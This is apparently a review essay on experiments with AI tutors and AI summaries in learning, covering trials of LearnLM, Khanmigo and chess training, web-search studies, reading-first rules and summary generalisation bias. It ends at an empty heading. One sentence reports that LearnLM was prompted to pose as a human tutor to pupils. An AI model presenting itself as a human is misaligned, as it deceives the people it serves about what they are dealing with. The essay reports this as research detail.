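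The UK trial compared three kinds of help for 165 pupils aged 13 to 15. The researchers randomly chose 91 pupils to get a prewritten hint after a wrong answer and 74 to get a live chat. They then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM supervised by a tutor.

| Help after a wrong answer | Got the same question right on the second try | Got the first question on the next topic right |
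|---|---|---|
| Prewritten hint | 65% | 56% |
| Human tutor | 91% | 61% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93% | 66% |

The second column mainly shows that the tutors could lead pupils to the right answer. The third is better evidence of learning, because pupils had to answer a new question. LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points on that question, but the uncertainty range is −1.4 to 12.4, so there may be no real difference. Its lead over prewritten hints is much more certain.

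The trial shows that a conversation helps more than a prewritten hint, but it doesn't show that withholding the answer helps, because the hints withheld it too. The chats looked the same to pupils whether or not AI was writing the messages, and LearnLM was prompted to pose as a human tutor, though the researchers had told pupils that their tutors might use AI. Pupils may try less hard for a tutor they know is a machine.

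### Adding a tutor to practice software

Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor in Khan Academy's practice software, which asks guiding questions instead of supplying answers. They ran a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where pupils who were behind in maths attended extra sessions. Randomly chosen year groups used Khan Academy with Khanmigo in those sessions, while the others kept their usual mix of teaching, worksheets and other software.

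Using Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores by 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be chance, and by 0.08 SD in the second. Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers a larger figure. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he focuses on an estimated gain of 0.14 SD for pupils who took part for a full year. Many pupils improved enough to leave the extra sessions but still counted in the results, so Oreopoulos and Low divided the second-year effect by the share of time that pupils actually spent in the programme:

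0.084 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 0.14

This is a reasonable estimate if pupils stopped benefiting once they left. If they kept some of the benefit, it is too high.

We can't learn much about Khanmigo from either figure, because pupils could have gained just from practising. Their scores rose by about 0.007 SD per hour of practice. In earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI tutor, the gain per hour was 0.005 SD on average and 0.009 in the classes that used their practice time best.

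Pupils also rarely used the tutor. In the second year, 96 percent tried it at least once, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of pupils' messages, 39 percent were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 24 percent were clicks on suggested prompts. Only 14.5 percent contained a mathematical question or any reasoning. The bare answers aren't necessarily a bad sign, since Khanmigo's questions often call for a number.

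In January 2026, Khan Academy tried to make Khanmigo harder to overlook by having it open by default soon after the page loaded, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils messaged it.

NUMI gives a better estimate of what a guardrailed tutor adds, because every pupil in the trial used the same platform. Oreopoulos and colleagues took more than 6,000 pupils and randomly gave some of them an AI tutor for one maths lesson. When pupils without AI made a mistake, they could see a worked solution, which FutureEd points out is easy to skim. The AI tutor instead took pupils through the problem step by step.

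Pupils with the AI tutor worked more slowly and finished about one question fewer in the first exercise, but they were more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. All the pupils took a short test a week later. Among those who had to get three questions in a row right, pupils with the AI tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the kind of question they had practised first, which is roughly as much as pupils gained from the practice itself. They did no better on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised.

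The three-point gain is marginally significant, and it is the most favourable of several comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely. It is still some evidence that leading pupils through a mistake teaches more than showing them a solution they can skip. The trial doesn't separate the effect of withholding answers from the tutor's other advantages, such as responding to each pupil's own mistake and keeping them on the problem for longer.

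### Adding an answer button

A chess experiment by Poulidis and two of the researchers behind the Turkish trial comes closer to isolating the effect of having answers available. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On-Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that they recruited more than 200 chess students for a 12-week training programme. Everyone got automatic tips at key moments, but one of two randomly assigned groups could also press a button to see the best move, the idea behind it and a suggested continuation. According to *Research platform overview*, on Poulidis's website, the button was the only difference between the groups.

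Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* reports that students who had a button for getting help improved by 30 percent, while students without it improved by 64 percent. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to students' control over when they got help. But the button also gave students complete answers, which they had to work out themselves from the automatic tips. A button that gave only a hint might have done less harm or none.

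Some students seem to have recognised the problem. When the researchers asked students with the button what kind of training they would prefer in future, 40 percent chose "no tips", the most popular answer, according to a blog post about the experiment (Glessmer, 2026). Both groups learned more than students who hadn't used the platform, so training with an answer button may still be better than no training. But the non-users weren't part of the experiment and may have been less keen on chess.

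On-demand help doesn't always do harm. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports an experiment in which 266 physics students could decide when to get AI feedback. On-demand feedback raised high achievers' scores by 0.38 SD without making them less independent in their studying, but lower achievers did become less independent. Letting students choose may therefore work better for those who are already good at judging what help they need.

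Maier and colleagues tested an assistant that offered only guidance at first but gave the full answer to anyone who explicitly asked. People who had practised fractions with it later solved 62 percent of the test problems on their own, while people who had practised without AI solved 65 percent. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the experiment was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable loss in learning.

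Fewer than 40 percent of the people with this assistant and no other intervention ever asked for a full answer. In Grace Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment, 61 percent said they had used the AI mainly for answers. Having to ask may have been enough to discourage people from copying. But Maier and colleagues had also told people they would later have to work without the assistant, which could have encouraged them to practise. Their experiment didn't include an assistant that volunteered answers, so it can't show whether offering guidance first prevented any harm.

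Some people also got written feedback after each problem. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to watch for in their understanding. On the test, people who got this feedback solved about 65 percent of the problems, compared with 60 percent for people who had the assistant but no feedback. The feedback raised scores only to the level of people who had practised without AI.

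This result is promising but uncertain. The feedback raised the odds of a right answer by an estimated 51 percent, with a margin of error from a 2 percent fall to a 133 percent rise. On average, people with feedback asked for the answer on about 0.5 fewer of the nine practice problems and solved about 0.3 more of the six test questions. That change in behaviour seems too small to explain the better scores. The feedback may have helped in other ways, such as by making people pay more attention to their method, or chance may have exaggerated the gain.

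### Students who don't want a hint

Students have mostly ignored other tutors besides Khanmigo. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another, instead of the two 30-minute sessions they were supposed to complete. Barshay calls this the "five-percent problem", because as a rule of thumb only about 5 percent of students use educational software as directed. Half of the pupils given Goblins, the maths tutor in Arizona, solved at least two problems a week, but only 6 percent used it for half an hour or more.

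Use was much higher in Sierra Leone, where classes averaged about 15 hours with Gemini over the trial, more than the 12 hours the researchers had asked for. Teachers there had planned whole lessons around it, so pupils didn't have to decide to ask for help. But getting students to use a tutor more won't necessarily teach them more. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which human tutors persuaded pupils to use a reading platform more, but reading scores didn't improve.

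Students who do use a tutor that withholds answers may find it frustrating. One Tennessee pupil asked Khanmigo to just give them the answer because they had already got the question wrong and saw no point in trying again. The complaint is reasonable if the software has already marked the answer wrong. The student would have more reason to continue if the tutor followed its explanation with a new question that counted.

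The teachers who supervised LearnLM often stepped in to prevent this kind of frustration. They edited or rewrote about a quarter of its messages, and 44 percent of those changes adjusted the pace of the conversation. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after pupils had found the answer and wanted to move on. One teacher said pupils often got frustrated and "lost complete interest in the question". The good results in the UK therefore come from pupils who never saw LearnLM's most annoying messages. An unsupervised version might have driven more pupils away.

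Students who lose patience can also open another chatbot. Shapiro and Lindemann note that students at their university already have Copilot and Gemini, and also use ChatGPT. Maier and colleagues cite research suggesting that students may get around guardrails when an unrestricted assistant is available. The research they cite also suggests that withholding answers can discourage weaker students and make them rely on the system more. The school trials took place in lessons, where a teacher could see what pupils were doing, so they don't show how much a student would learn from a guardrailed tutor at home, where an ordinary chatbot is also available.

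## What do people learn from an AI synthesis compared with the sources behind it?

Tutors that withhold answers are designed for students practising with exercises. Someone who wants to know how to grow vegetables usually has no exercise to do, and can read either an AI's synthesis or the web pages and books behind it. The largest body of direct evidence comparing the two is *Experimental Evidence Of The Effects Of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025), which reports seven experiments with 10,462 people.

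### Chatbots and web links

In one experiment, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Some learned about it through Google and others from ChatGPT, and then everyone wrote the advice. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that, across the experiments, people who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter and more similar to other people's.

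To rule out the possibility that Google and ChatGPT had given people different information, Melumad and Yun had another 1,979 people type a single query and showed them all the same results, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. People might also approach the two products differently, so everyone in a third experiment used Google. Some learned about healthy living from its ordinary results, and others from its AI-generated summary, called "AI Overview". The AI summaries led people to write thinner advice in both experiments.

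In another version of the experiment, ChatGPT's answers included live links to the original sources, and the results were the same. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* reports that only about one in four of the roughly 800 participants clicked on any link. So adding links to a finished answer does little, because most people ignore them. The experiment can't show how much people would have learned if they had followed the links.

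The pattern is too consistent to be chance, but it may be small. With 1,979 people split into two groups, a gap of only about 0.09 SD would be statistically significant. People with AI summaries also spent less time learning, which could explain part of the difference. When Contractor and Reyes gave students with and without AI the same 35 minutes, those with AI learned more.

### Does richer advice mean deeper knowledge?

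Melumad and Yun judged the depth of participants' knowledge using self-reported learning, human ratings of their advice, and software analysis of the text. None of these measures tested what participants knew.

Self-reports are a poor guide to learning. In a study by Kreijkes and colleagues, pupils who preferred the AI to taking notes thought the easier method was better than it was. In Melumad and Yun's experiments, by contrast, people who used the easier method said they had learned less. They may have been right, or they may have judged their learning by how long they had spent.

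The ratings are more convincing because they came from other people. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), 1,501 evaluators who didn't know where the advice came from found the AI group's advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. But readers may find longer advice more informative whether or not its author knows more. Originality is also an odd standard for gardening advice, since the right time to plant tomatoes in a given place is the same for everyone.

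Another problem is that people were paid the same however good their advice was, so those with a neat summary had little reason to add to it. They may have known more than they wrote. Melumad and Yun suggest that AI may be less useful than web search for learning how to do things, but the gardening experiments didn't require participants to grow anything.

Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Engaging With AI*, tested memory directly. Participants answered 12 short essay questions, such as what threatens sea turtles, using either Google without AI or a chatbot whose answers they could check on the web. About half an hour later, they took a surprise memory test. The web group got 50.6 percent right and the chatbot group 43.3 percent, a gap of roughly 0.4 SD. That is sizeable, but the analysis covered only 56 people, and a study that small would need a gap of about half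 an SD to reach significance, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts Melumad and Yun's.

How people used their tool seems to have mattered more than which tool they had. In both groups, those who opened more websites remembered more, and those who pasted in more of their answers remembered less. The web group pasted in about half of its answers without changing a word, so having the sources in front of them didn't make people synthesise them. Chatbot users who checked at least one answer on the web scored 51 percent on the memory test, and those who never did scored 30 percent. But people chose whether to check, and the careful ones might have remembered more anyway. The chatbot also ran on Phi-3, a small model much weaker than current assistants.

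*Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024) tested reasoning and found a clearer result. Students used either ChatGPT or Google to decide what to recommend about nanoparticles in sunscreen, a question on which the evidence is unsettled. Students with ChatGPT found the work less demanding than those with Google but justified their recommendations less well. This task is closer to the council member's than gardening is, because the conflict between sources was part of what students had to learn about, and a summary that resolves the conflict removes that part.

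### When the summary teaches more

Older evidence, from summaries written before AI, is much more favourable. In *A comparison of texts and their summaries*, Reder and Anderson (1980) compared chapters from college textbooks in several fields with summaries written to convey the main points. Students who studied the summaries did better than those who studied the chapters after 20 minutes, after a week, and after six to twelve months. This suggests that the advantage didn't come only from easier reading, because by the Bjorks' account such an advantage should fade over time.

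One likely reason is that a chapter's examples, asides and repetition take up time and attention that a student with a summary can spend on the main points. Summaries may also help people use what they have learned. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which summaries improved both recall and transfer to related subjects.

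These results don't carry over to AI automatically. People who knew the subject wrote Reder and Anderson's summaries to convey the points students were supposed to learn. An assistant has to guess which points matter to the reader. A summary is also bound to look good on a test of the main points, and would look worse on one about the examples.

A more recent study, *RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), suggests that AI can do well when it has some idea of what the reader wants. Fifty people without medical training read summaries of six reviews of medical research. For three of the reviews, they read a plain-language summary by the review's author or editor. For the other three, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote them a personalised summary. They understood the reviews better with the personalised summaries and rated those summaries more highly.

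Neither kind of summary is a primary source, so the study compares one synthesis with another. The personalised summaries also followed a conversation in which readers had to think of three questions, so they had already worked out what they didn't understand and got some answers before seeing the summary. Everyone read the expert summaries first, so practice may have helped with the personalised ones, though Chan and colleagues found no sign of steady improvement within either set.

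Chan and colleagues tested ways of personalising summaries with five AI models and found that, despite its benefits, personalisation could increase the risk of invented claims and of reinforcing what readers already believed. For example, a reader whose questions show distrust of statins might get a summary that dwells on side effects. The summary would suit that reader and might score highly for clarity, but it would be a worse account of the evidence.

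Chan and colleagues also mention earlier research in which people rated AI-written and human-written summaries about equally but understood more from the human-written ones. So a high rating for a summary, personalised or not, is weak evidence that its readers understood the subject.

### What skilled readers lose

Whether an AI summary helps someone understand a text can depend on how well they already read. *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* (Etkin, Etkin and colleagues, 2025) tested four AI tools on college-aged readers, using passages based on the ACT, an American college admissions test. Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025) report in *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* that people who were already good readers understood less from AI summaries than from the original text. Etkin and colleagues suggest that the summaries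 left out details these readers needed. The tools helped weaker readers more.

A summary that leaves things out limits how much anyone can learn from it. This hurts readers who would have learned more than that from the original, but weaker readers could still learn more from the summary. Suppose a test has ten questions and the summary contains the answers to seven. A skilled reader who would get nine right from the original can get at most seven from the summary, apart from lucky guesses. A weaker reader who would get lost in the original and answer only five might manage six from the summary.

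This would also explain why Etkin and colleagues' result differs from Reder and Anderson's. A good summary of a textbook chapter keeps the main points, and an exam on the chapter mostly covers those. Questions on reading tests are often about a detail or what a particular phrase implies, which are the first things a summary leaves out.

The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because each person tried each tool only once. If researchers judge reading skill from a single passage, some readers who look skilled were just lucky, and they will tend to do worse on the next passage with or without AI. Readers who look weak will tend to improve for the same reason. Better instructions to the AI might also have produced summaries that kept more detail.

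### Covering more, connecting less

Saying that one group learned "more" can hide a difference in what each group learned. In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring*, Momeni and Hoeber (2026) had 36 people research an unfamiliar topic in two sessions a week apart. Everyone searched a university library and Wikipedia and saved what they found. The only difference was that one group got AI summaries of their saved sources, which they could correct and fact-check, while the other group wrote their own notes.

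At the end of the second session, everyone wrote a short account of the topic. People with AI summaries covered more concepts, while people who had taken notes made richer connections between them. The AI group had also resumed work faster after a week away, and they rated their knowledge of the subject more highly, but the note-takers were more certain of what they knew.

With so few people, the real differences could easily be smaller or larger than they looked, and the account came straight after more searching, so it didn't measure what people would remember later. But the result is plausible. A person writing a note on three articles has to decide how they bear on one another. In an AI summary, those connections are already made, so the reader can take in each point without asking how it relates to the next. A council member might prefer the broader coverage when preparing for a wide-ranging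 meeting, but understanding the connections would be worth more before a vote on one contested proposal.

### Being told and understanding

Philosophers debate the related question of what one person can pass on to another by telling them. Most agree that knowledge can be passed on this way. If a reliable friend says the last train leaves at 11:40, you know when it leaves. Alison Hills, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that understanding is different. In Hills's view, to understand why something is true, a person must be able to follow an explanation of it, give the explanation in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reasons, and do the same in similar cases. These are abilities, and people don't gain abilities just by believing what someone says.

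If a bus company raises fares by 10 percent and loses 5 percent of its riders, its revenue rises by 4.5 percent. A student can learn this fact from an assistant. If the company loses 20 percent of its riders instead, revenue falls by 12 percent, because 1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88. A student who understood the first answer can work this out, but one who only believed it may say that raising fares raises revenue.

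The main reply is that understanding why something is true is just a kind of knowledge, so people can pass it on like other knowledge. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa defends this view of understanding, and simple cases support it. If a baker says the bread didn't rise because the yeast was dead, anyone who knows what yeast does understands at once, without having to practise anything.

Hills can answer that the listener did the important part by connecting the dead yeast with what they already knew. Someone who had never heard of yeast could repeat the baker's sentence and still not understand why the bread was flat. That seems right, but it also narrows the disagreement. An explanation can produce understanding when the listener can connect its parts, and the more parts it has, the less likely it is that hearing it once will be enough.

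Hills's argument counts against summaries that give conclusions without the reasons, and against readers who stop once they have the conclusion. It is a weaker case for primary sources than it may seem, because a student can memorise a textbook's conclusions as easily as a chatbot's. A reader may also understand more from an assistant that sets out every step of an argument than from a long report they skimmed.

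Suppose a consultant's report recommends closing a library for three reasons. Visits have fallen by 40 percent, most remaining users can reach a larger library by bus within 20 minutes, and the savings would pay for longer opening hours there. A council member reads an AI summary and can accurately repeat that the consultant recommends closure because few people would lose out. Then the bus company cancels the route. The council member can't tell whether the recommendation still holds, because they remember only the conclusion. Someone who knew the three reasons would see that the second had failed and ask how many users are now cut off.

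A summary with all three reasons would solve that problem. It wouldn't help if the summary left out the flaw itself, such as the consultant having surveyed library users only in August, when schools were closed. The member could discover that only by reading the report or asking the assistant how the consultant knew who used the library. But people won't think to ask about a survey unless they see that the conclusion depends on one.

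A reader who can't reconstruct the argument may also pick up the summary's slant. Xu and colleagues showed 2,004 people mock search pages on debated health issues, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, readers' attitudes moved about a quarter of a standard deviation towards the summary's side. Summaries that stressed benefits had more influence on people who knew less about the issue. The summaries were deliberately one-sided, and a one-sided article might have persuaded people just as well. But someone who reads several articles is likely to find disagreements that they wouldn't see in a single summary.

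## Does it help to make people read the text first?

Many teachers tell students to read a text before they look at an AI summary of it. Eaton (2026) defends this rule in *AI-Generated Reading Summaries Are Enough*, a chapter that rejects the claim in its title.

One reason to have people read the text first is that they can then see what a summary has left out. Eaton, who teaches writing, worked with students to compare AI summaries with the original articles, including one on authority within communities. The summaries of that article correctly explained that a community grants authority, can take it away and keeps renegotiating it, but they didn't explain that authority also depends on being able to speak and be heard in the way the community expects. A student who had read only the summaries would have had no reason to suspect anything was missing.

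Eaton's other reason is that writers connect ideas from different texts while they read, and a summary treats each text in isolation. On this view, using a summary should add a step and make reading take longer. For example, readers could summarise each section separately, then combine the summaries and check what was left out.

The chapter draws on interviews, focus groups and Eaton's own classes. These are good sources on how students use summaries, but they didn't include a comparison between students who read the text first and students who didn't.

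### Ten minutes of compulsory reading

Fischer and colleagues tested this in their Berlin experiment and expected reading first to work better. The 0.23 SD gain they found from an AI tutor combined the results of two groups. One had the tutor and the textbook excerpt for all 25 minutes. The other had only the excerpt for ten minutes, then got the tutor for the remaining 15.

| | Tutor throughout | Ten minutes' reading, then tutor |
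|---|---|---|
| Students | 102 | 120 |
| Score, compared with text only | +0.34 SD | +0.13 SD |
| Time before first message to the tutor | 5.7 minutes | 11.2 minutes |
| Messages sent | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Confidence, compared with text only | +0.20 SD | +0.22 SD |

Students who had the tutor throughout clearly did better than the 112 students who had only the text. Students who had to read the text first may not have done better than the text-only group, since the difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.37 SD.

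The evidence that the delay harmed students is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the abstract, unrestricted access "significantly outperforms" restricted access, but in the main text the difference is only marginally significant, since chance alone would produce one this large 6.6 percent of the time. Judging from that figure, the delay may have had no effect on students, or it may have set them back by about 0.4 SD. It is unlikely to have given them a worthwhile benefit, which is the purpose of the rule.

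Perhaps the rule didn't help partly because students were already reading. Those who could use the tutor at once still waited almost six minutes before writing to it, so compulsory reading added only about five and a half minutes. However, the researchers stopped counting reading time at the first message, so they don't know how much of the excerpt each student eventually read.

Students who had the tutor throughout sent few messages at first and more as time went on, while those who had to wait sent a burst as soon as it became available, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think that questions had piled up during the compulsory reading, whereas students in the other group could clear up confusion as it arose. That is plausible, because someone who misunderstands page two may carry the mistake through the next five pages.

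But the delay also cut students' time with the tutor from 25 minutes to 15. They sent just as many messages, so they had less time to think about each reply. A fairer test of the order would give both groups equal time with the tutor.

The students' requests don't support the rule either. Among students who had the tutor throughout, the share of messages asking for summaries, simpler explanations or flashcards was about seven percentage points higher, and the share asking about concepts was about eight points lower. Both differences were only marginally significant. If they are real, the group that scored higher asked for more of the help the rule is meant to discourage.

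After the test, the researchers asked everyone how long a person aiming for the best score should read before turning to the tutor. Students who had only the text said about 17 minutes on average, and those who had used the tutor said about 15 and a half. But the highest-scoring group had waited less than six minutes. Nobody had to wait 16 minutes, so a longer delay might still work better than a ten-minute one, but these results give no reason to expect it.

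Students' feelings about the delay were misleading too. Those who had to read first enjoyed preparing for the test more than students with only the text. They were also about as confident as students who had the tutor throughout, although they seem to have gained less.

The conditions of the experiment favored early AI use. Students took the multiple-choice test immediately, when easy help tends to look most effective. They couldn't take notes or highlight, so those waiting for the tutor could do little except read. All students also had to stay for the full time and earned €0.25 for each right answer, whereas a student at home might use the tutor to finish the reading sooner. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately chose a clear textbook, and the tutor ran on GPT-4. A newer model might have helped students more, especially with a badly written chapter.

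Compulsory reading might still help students who would otherwise rely on AI too much. The tutor raised scores by 0.50 SD among students who cared less about being bored during the experiment, but by almost nothing among those who cared more. Fischer and colleagues combined the two tutor groups in this analysis, so we don't know whether the delay helped the students who cared more about being bored. They describe these comparisons as only suggestive.

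### Starting alone on a harder question

A later experiment tested a delay on a task much like the council member's. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they sat on a city council. A company had polluted the city's water and was offering to deal with the damage if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents, some irrelevant or untrustworthy, and had to write an essay defending a decision.

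Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes. They could use a chatbot, which had all the documents, for only the first third of that time, only the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and comments on how far to trust them, and lost points for errors. Afterwards, participants summarised as many of the documents as they could from memory.

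| When people had AI | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.8 | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Last third | 1.9 | 5.8 | 2.6 |
| Never | 2.8 | 5.8 | 3.0 |

When people had ten minutes, those who had AI from the start wrote better essays than those who got it for only the last three minutes or so, but with 30 minutes, those who started without AI did better. The overall pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, though no difference between any two groups' essay scores at 30 minutes was statistically significant. So the evidence is strong that the best time to start using AI depends on how long people have, and weaker that starting alone is better when they have plenty of time.

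This is awkward for Eaton's rule, because students often turn to summaries when they are short of time. Even if reading first is good advice for a student with a free afternoon, it may be bad advice for one whose class starts in ten minutes.

Among people given 30 minutes, those who had AI throughout remembered significantly fewer documents than those who never had it. People who got it late fell in between, and their recall didn't differ significantly from either group's. Getting AI late may therefore have protected some of their memory, but the experiment was too small to tell.

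Late access seemed to make people's reasoning less one-sided. Among people given 30 minutes, those who got AI at the end made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but split them more evenly for and against the offer. Eight of the 48 people with late access had argued only against the offer until they got the chatbot. They then added an average of about two arguments in favour that had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. A council member could likewise form a provisional view and then ask an assistant what they had overlooked.

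Waiting may have worked better here than in Berlin because the tasks and measures differed. People could also use the chatbot while writing their essays, so the essay scores don't measure unassisted performance.

What people did while they waited may also matter. The Berlin students could only read, while Zhi and colleagues' participants had a decision to make and an essay to start. Zhi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in maths and creative writing in which later access to AI also worked better. In those experiments too, people worked on the task themselves before getting help.

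### Giving readers something to do

An assistant could lock its chat window for ten minutes while an economics student reads a chapter, but this only delays help. It could instead answer questions from the start and ask the student to predict what happens to a bus company that loses 20 percent of its riders, which gives the student a way to use the chapter.

Kreijkes and colleagues tested one such task, note-taking, without any delay. The 344 pupils in their final analysis each studied one short history passage with only a GPT-3.5 chatbot. For another passage, 184 of them took notes without the chatbot, and the other 160 took notes with it.

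Some pupils took notes on one passage and used the chatbot for another. Three days later, they scored 10.8 out of 20 for remembering facts from the passage they had taken notes on, and 8.8 for the chatbot passage. On questions that required them to connect ideas, they scored 4.9 out of 12 with notes and 4.0 with the chatbot. Both differences were about 0.4 standard deviations. Combining notes with the chatbot led to scores only about 0.13 standard deviations higher on both measures than using the chatbot alone.

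Copying may explain the smaller gain. About a quarter of the pupils who had both tools wrote notes that overlapped heavily with the chatbot's replies, and 16 percent copied almost everything. Kreijkes and colleagues suggest letting pupils read the text and question the AI first, then take notes without the AI, but they haven't tested this.

Of the pupils who compared the chatbot with notes, 42 percent preferred the chatbot, 27 percent preferred notes, and the rest had no preference or weren't sure. The chatbot was the most popular choice, but fewer than half of these pupils preferred it, so the abstract's phrase "most students" is inaccurate.

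The experiment had no group that only read, so it can't show whether the chatbot helped or harmed pupils compared with reading alone. The test covered only the passage, so it may also have missed some of what pupils learned from the chatbot. Pupils most often asked about things beyond the passage, such as why it took so long to free Nelson Mandela.

*Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025) compared students who used Learn Your Way, Google's AI-rebuilt textbook, with students who used an ordinary PDF reader. The Learn Your Way group scored higher on tests taken immediately and three days later. Students could study for 20 to 40 minutes, so differences in study time may have contributed, but the result is evidence against assuming that the benefits of AI help always fade within days.

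In another experiment, reported in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension* (Klopukh, 2026), people read several passages and then either reread them, reviewed a study guide written by ChatGPT, or reviewed a guide with blanks to fill in. Neither guide led to higher overall test scores than rereading, which is itself a fairly weak way to study.

Filling in blanks helped people answer questions about the missing information and made them less overconfident. The narrow gain resembles Slamecka and Graf's finding that producing a word helped people remember that word but not the cue beside it. A task seems to help most with whatever it makes people produce, so an assistant that asks about a trivial detail may teach only that detail.

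However, more work for the reader doesn't reliably mean more learning. *Designing and Evaluating AI Margin Notes in Document Reader Software* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026) tested six ways of adding notes beside a text. Thirty-two people read six short documents, using a different method for each. They always chose which passages to annotate. Depending on the method, the AI then wrote a summary, left blanks in a summary, answered the reader's question, set a practice question or commented on the reader's own note. With the sixth, people wrote notes without AI.

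Two hours later, they had one minute to answer six multiple-choice questions on each document. The median score was 4 with AI summaries and 5 with every other method, a difference that just missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). Participants gave writing notes alone a median effort rating of 62.5 out of 100, compared with 10 for getting summaries. Joshi and Vogel then repeated the experiment with a one-day wait before the test, and separately with harder documents and a more detailed test, but still found no significant differences in comprehension.

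These results conflict with Kreijkes and colleagues' less than they seem to. A study of 32 people with a six-question test could easily miss an effect of 0.4 SD, and the only hint of a difference was also against the method that gave readers the least to do. But there was no sign that the most demanding methods worked best, so if giving readers a task does help, the task may not need to be hard. Summaries with blanks took readers only about a minute longer than plain summaries and were the most popular method.

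### Leaving the interpretation to the reader

An assistant can also undo the benefit of a task by doing it for the reader. TextWalk, the prototype that Agustin audited, had instructions meant to prevent this. It was supposed to describe how a passage is organised before discussing what it means, tie explanations to the text, and leave open questions unresolved. It was also supposed to let readers choose what kind of help they wanted and decline requests to replace the reading.

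Agustin's audit tested ten prompts on twelve texts. The first three prompts asked for ordinary help, such as finding the main idea. The next three asked what the author was claiming, what the author assumed and what questions a reader should ask. The last four asked for shortcuts, including a summary "so I don't have to read it".

Of the 120 replies, 20 followed the rules only partly. None of these came from the first three prompts, and most came from the three about interpretation. TextWalk responded as Agustin intended to all twelve requests for a summary to use instead of reading the text. It made mistakes more often when the prompt asked for the author's point in simple terms, because a plain explanation of the passage could also replace reading it.

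So it may be easier to make an assistant insist on reading than to make it leave the interpretation to the reader. Suppose the council member has read the whole report on the library and asks what it assumes. An assistant following TextWalk's rules might point to the section on library users and ask when the consultant surveyed them. A more direct reply would explain that an August survey misses children who use the library during term. That reply is accurate, and a member with an hour before the vote may prefer it, but the assistant rather than the member has found the flaw, even though the member read the report first.

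Agustin scored the replies alone, using rules written to match TextWalk's design, and then had Claude and Gemini score them again. Gemini judged that the large majority followed the rules and found no outright violations, while Claude passed far fewer. The two models mostly agreed on whether replies stuck to the text, but often disagreed on whether replies left the reader enough to do. A developer who used one of these models to check a reading assistant could therefore get a reassuring or worrying result from the same conversations, depending on the model.

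## Can readers check an AI's account against the original, and do they?

People who haven't read the original must either trust a summary or check it, and a summary can mislead without containing an obvious mistake.

Suppose a trial found that an inhaler reduced asthma attacks over 12 weeks in 120 adults with mild asthma. An assistant could leave out that the asthma was mild, or advise everyone with asthma to use the inhaler. It could credit the trial to the wrong hospital, or link to a real article about inhalers that never mentions the trial. Someone who didn't know the research would find all of these answers convincing.

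AI search tools can produce bad links partly because of how they work. Allison, DeRewal and Reed (2026) explain in *Generative AI Can Do My Research for Me* that the tool finds relevant passages on the web, adds them to the user's question and generates an answer with links attached. The tool retrieves the passages without the rest of the page, and nothing in the process guarantees that the answer matches the links.

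### Summaries that go further than the research

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts they summarized. It counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people instead of the people studied, used the present tense instead of the past, or recommended an action. The table shows the share of texts with a broad conclusion, for 100 medical abstracts and some of the models' summaries of them.

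| | Asked only to summarise | Also asked to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Original abstracts | 20% | 20% |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries from four of these five models broader, so readers still need to check a summary even if they asked for an accurate one. Peters and Chin-Yee also report that newer models tended to do worse, but their data are mixed. Broad conclusions appeared in 41 percent of the summaries from ChatGPT-4.5, one of the newest models they tested, a lower share than for GPT-4 Turbo or ChatGPT-4o.

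Some of these changes are harmless. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" would mislead few readers, and other evidence may justify a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't assess whether it did, so their figures measure how often summaries departed from the original, and summaries misled readers less often than that.

Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at 100 full medical articles that experts had summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' conclusions weren't significantly broader than those of the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts'.

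### News answers with the wrong sources

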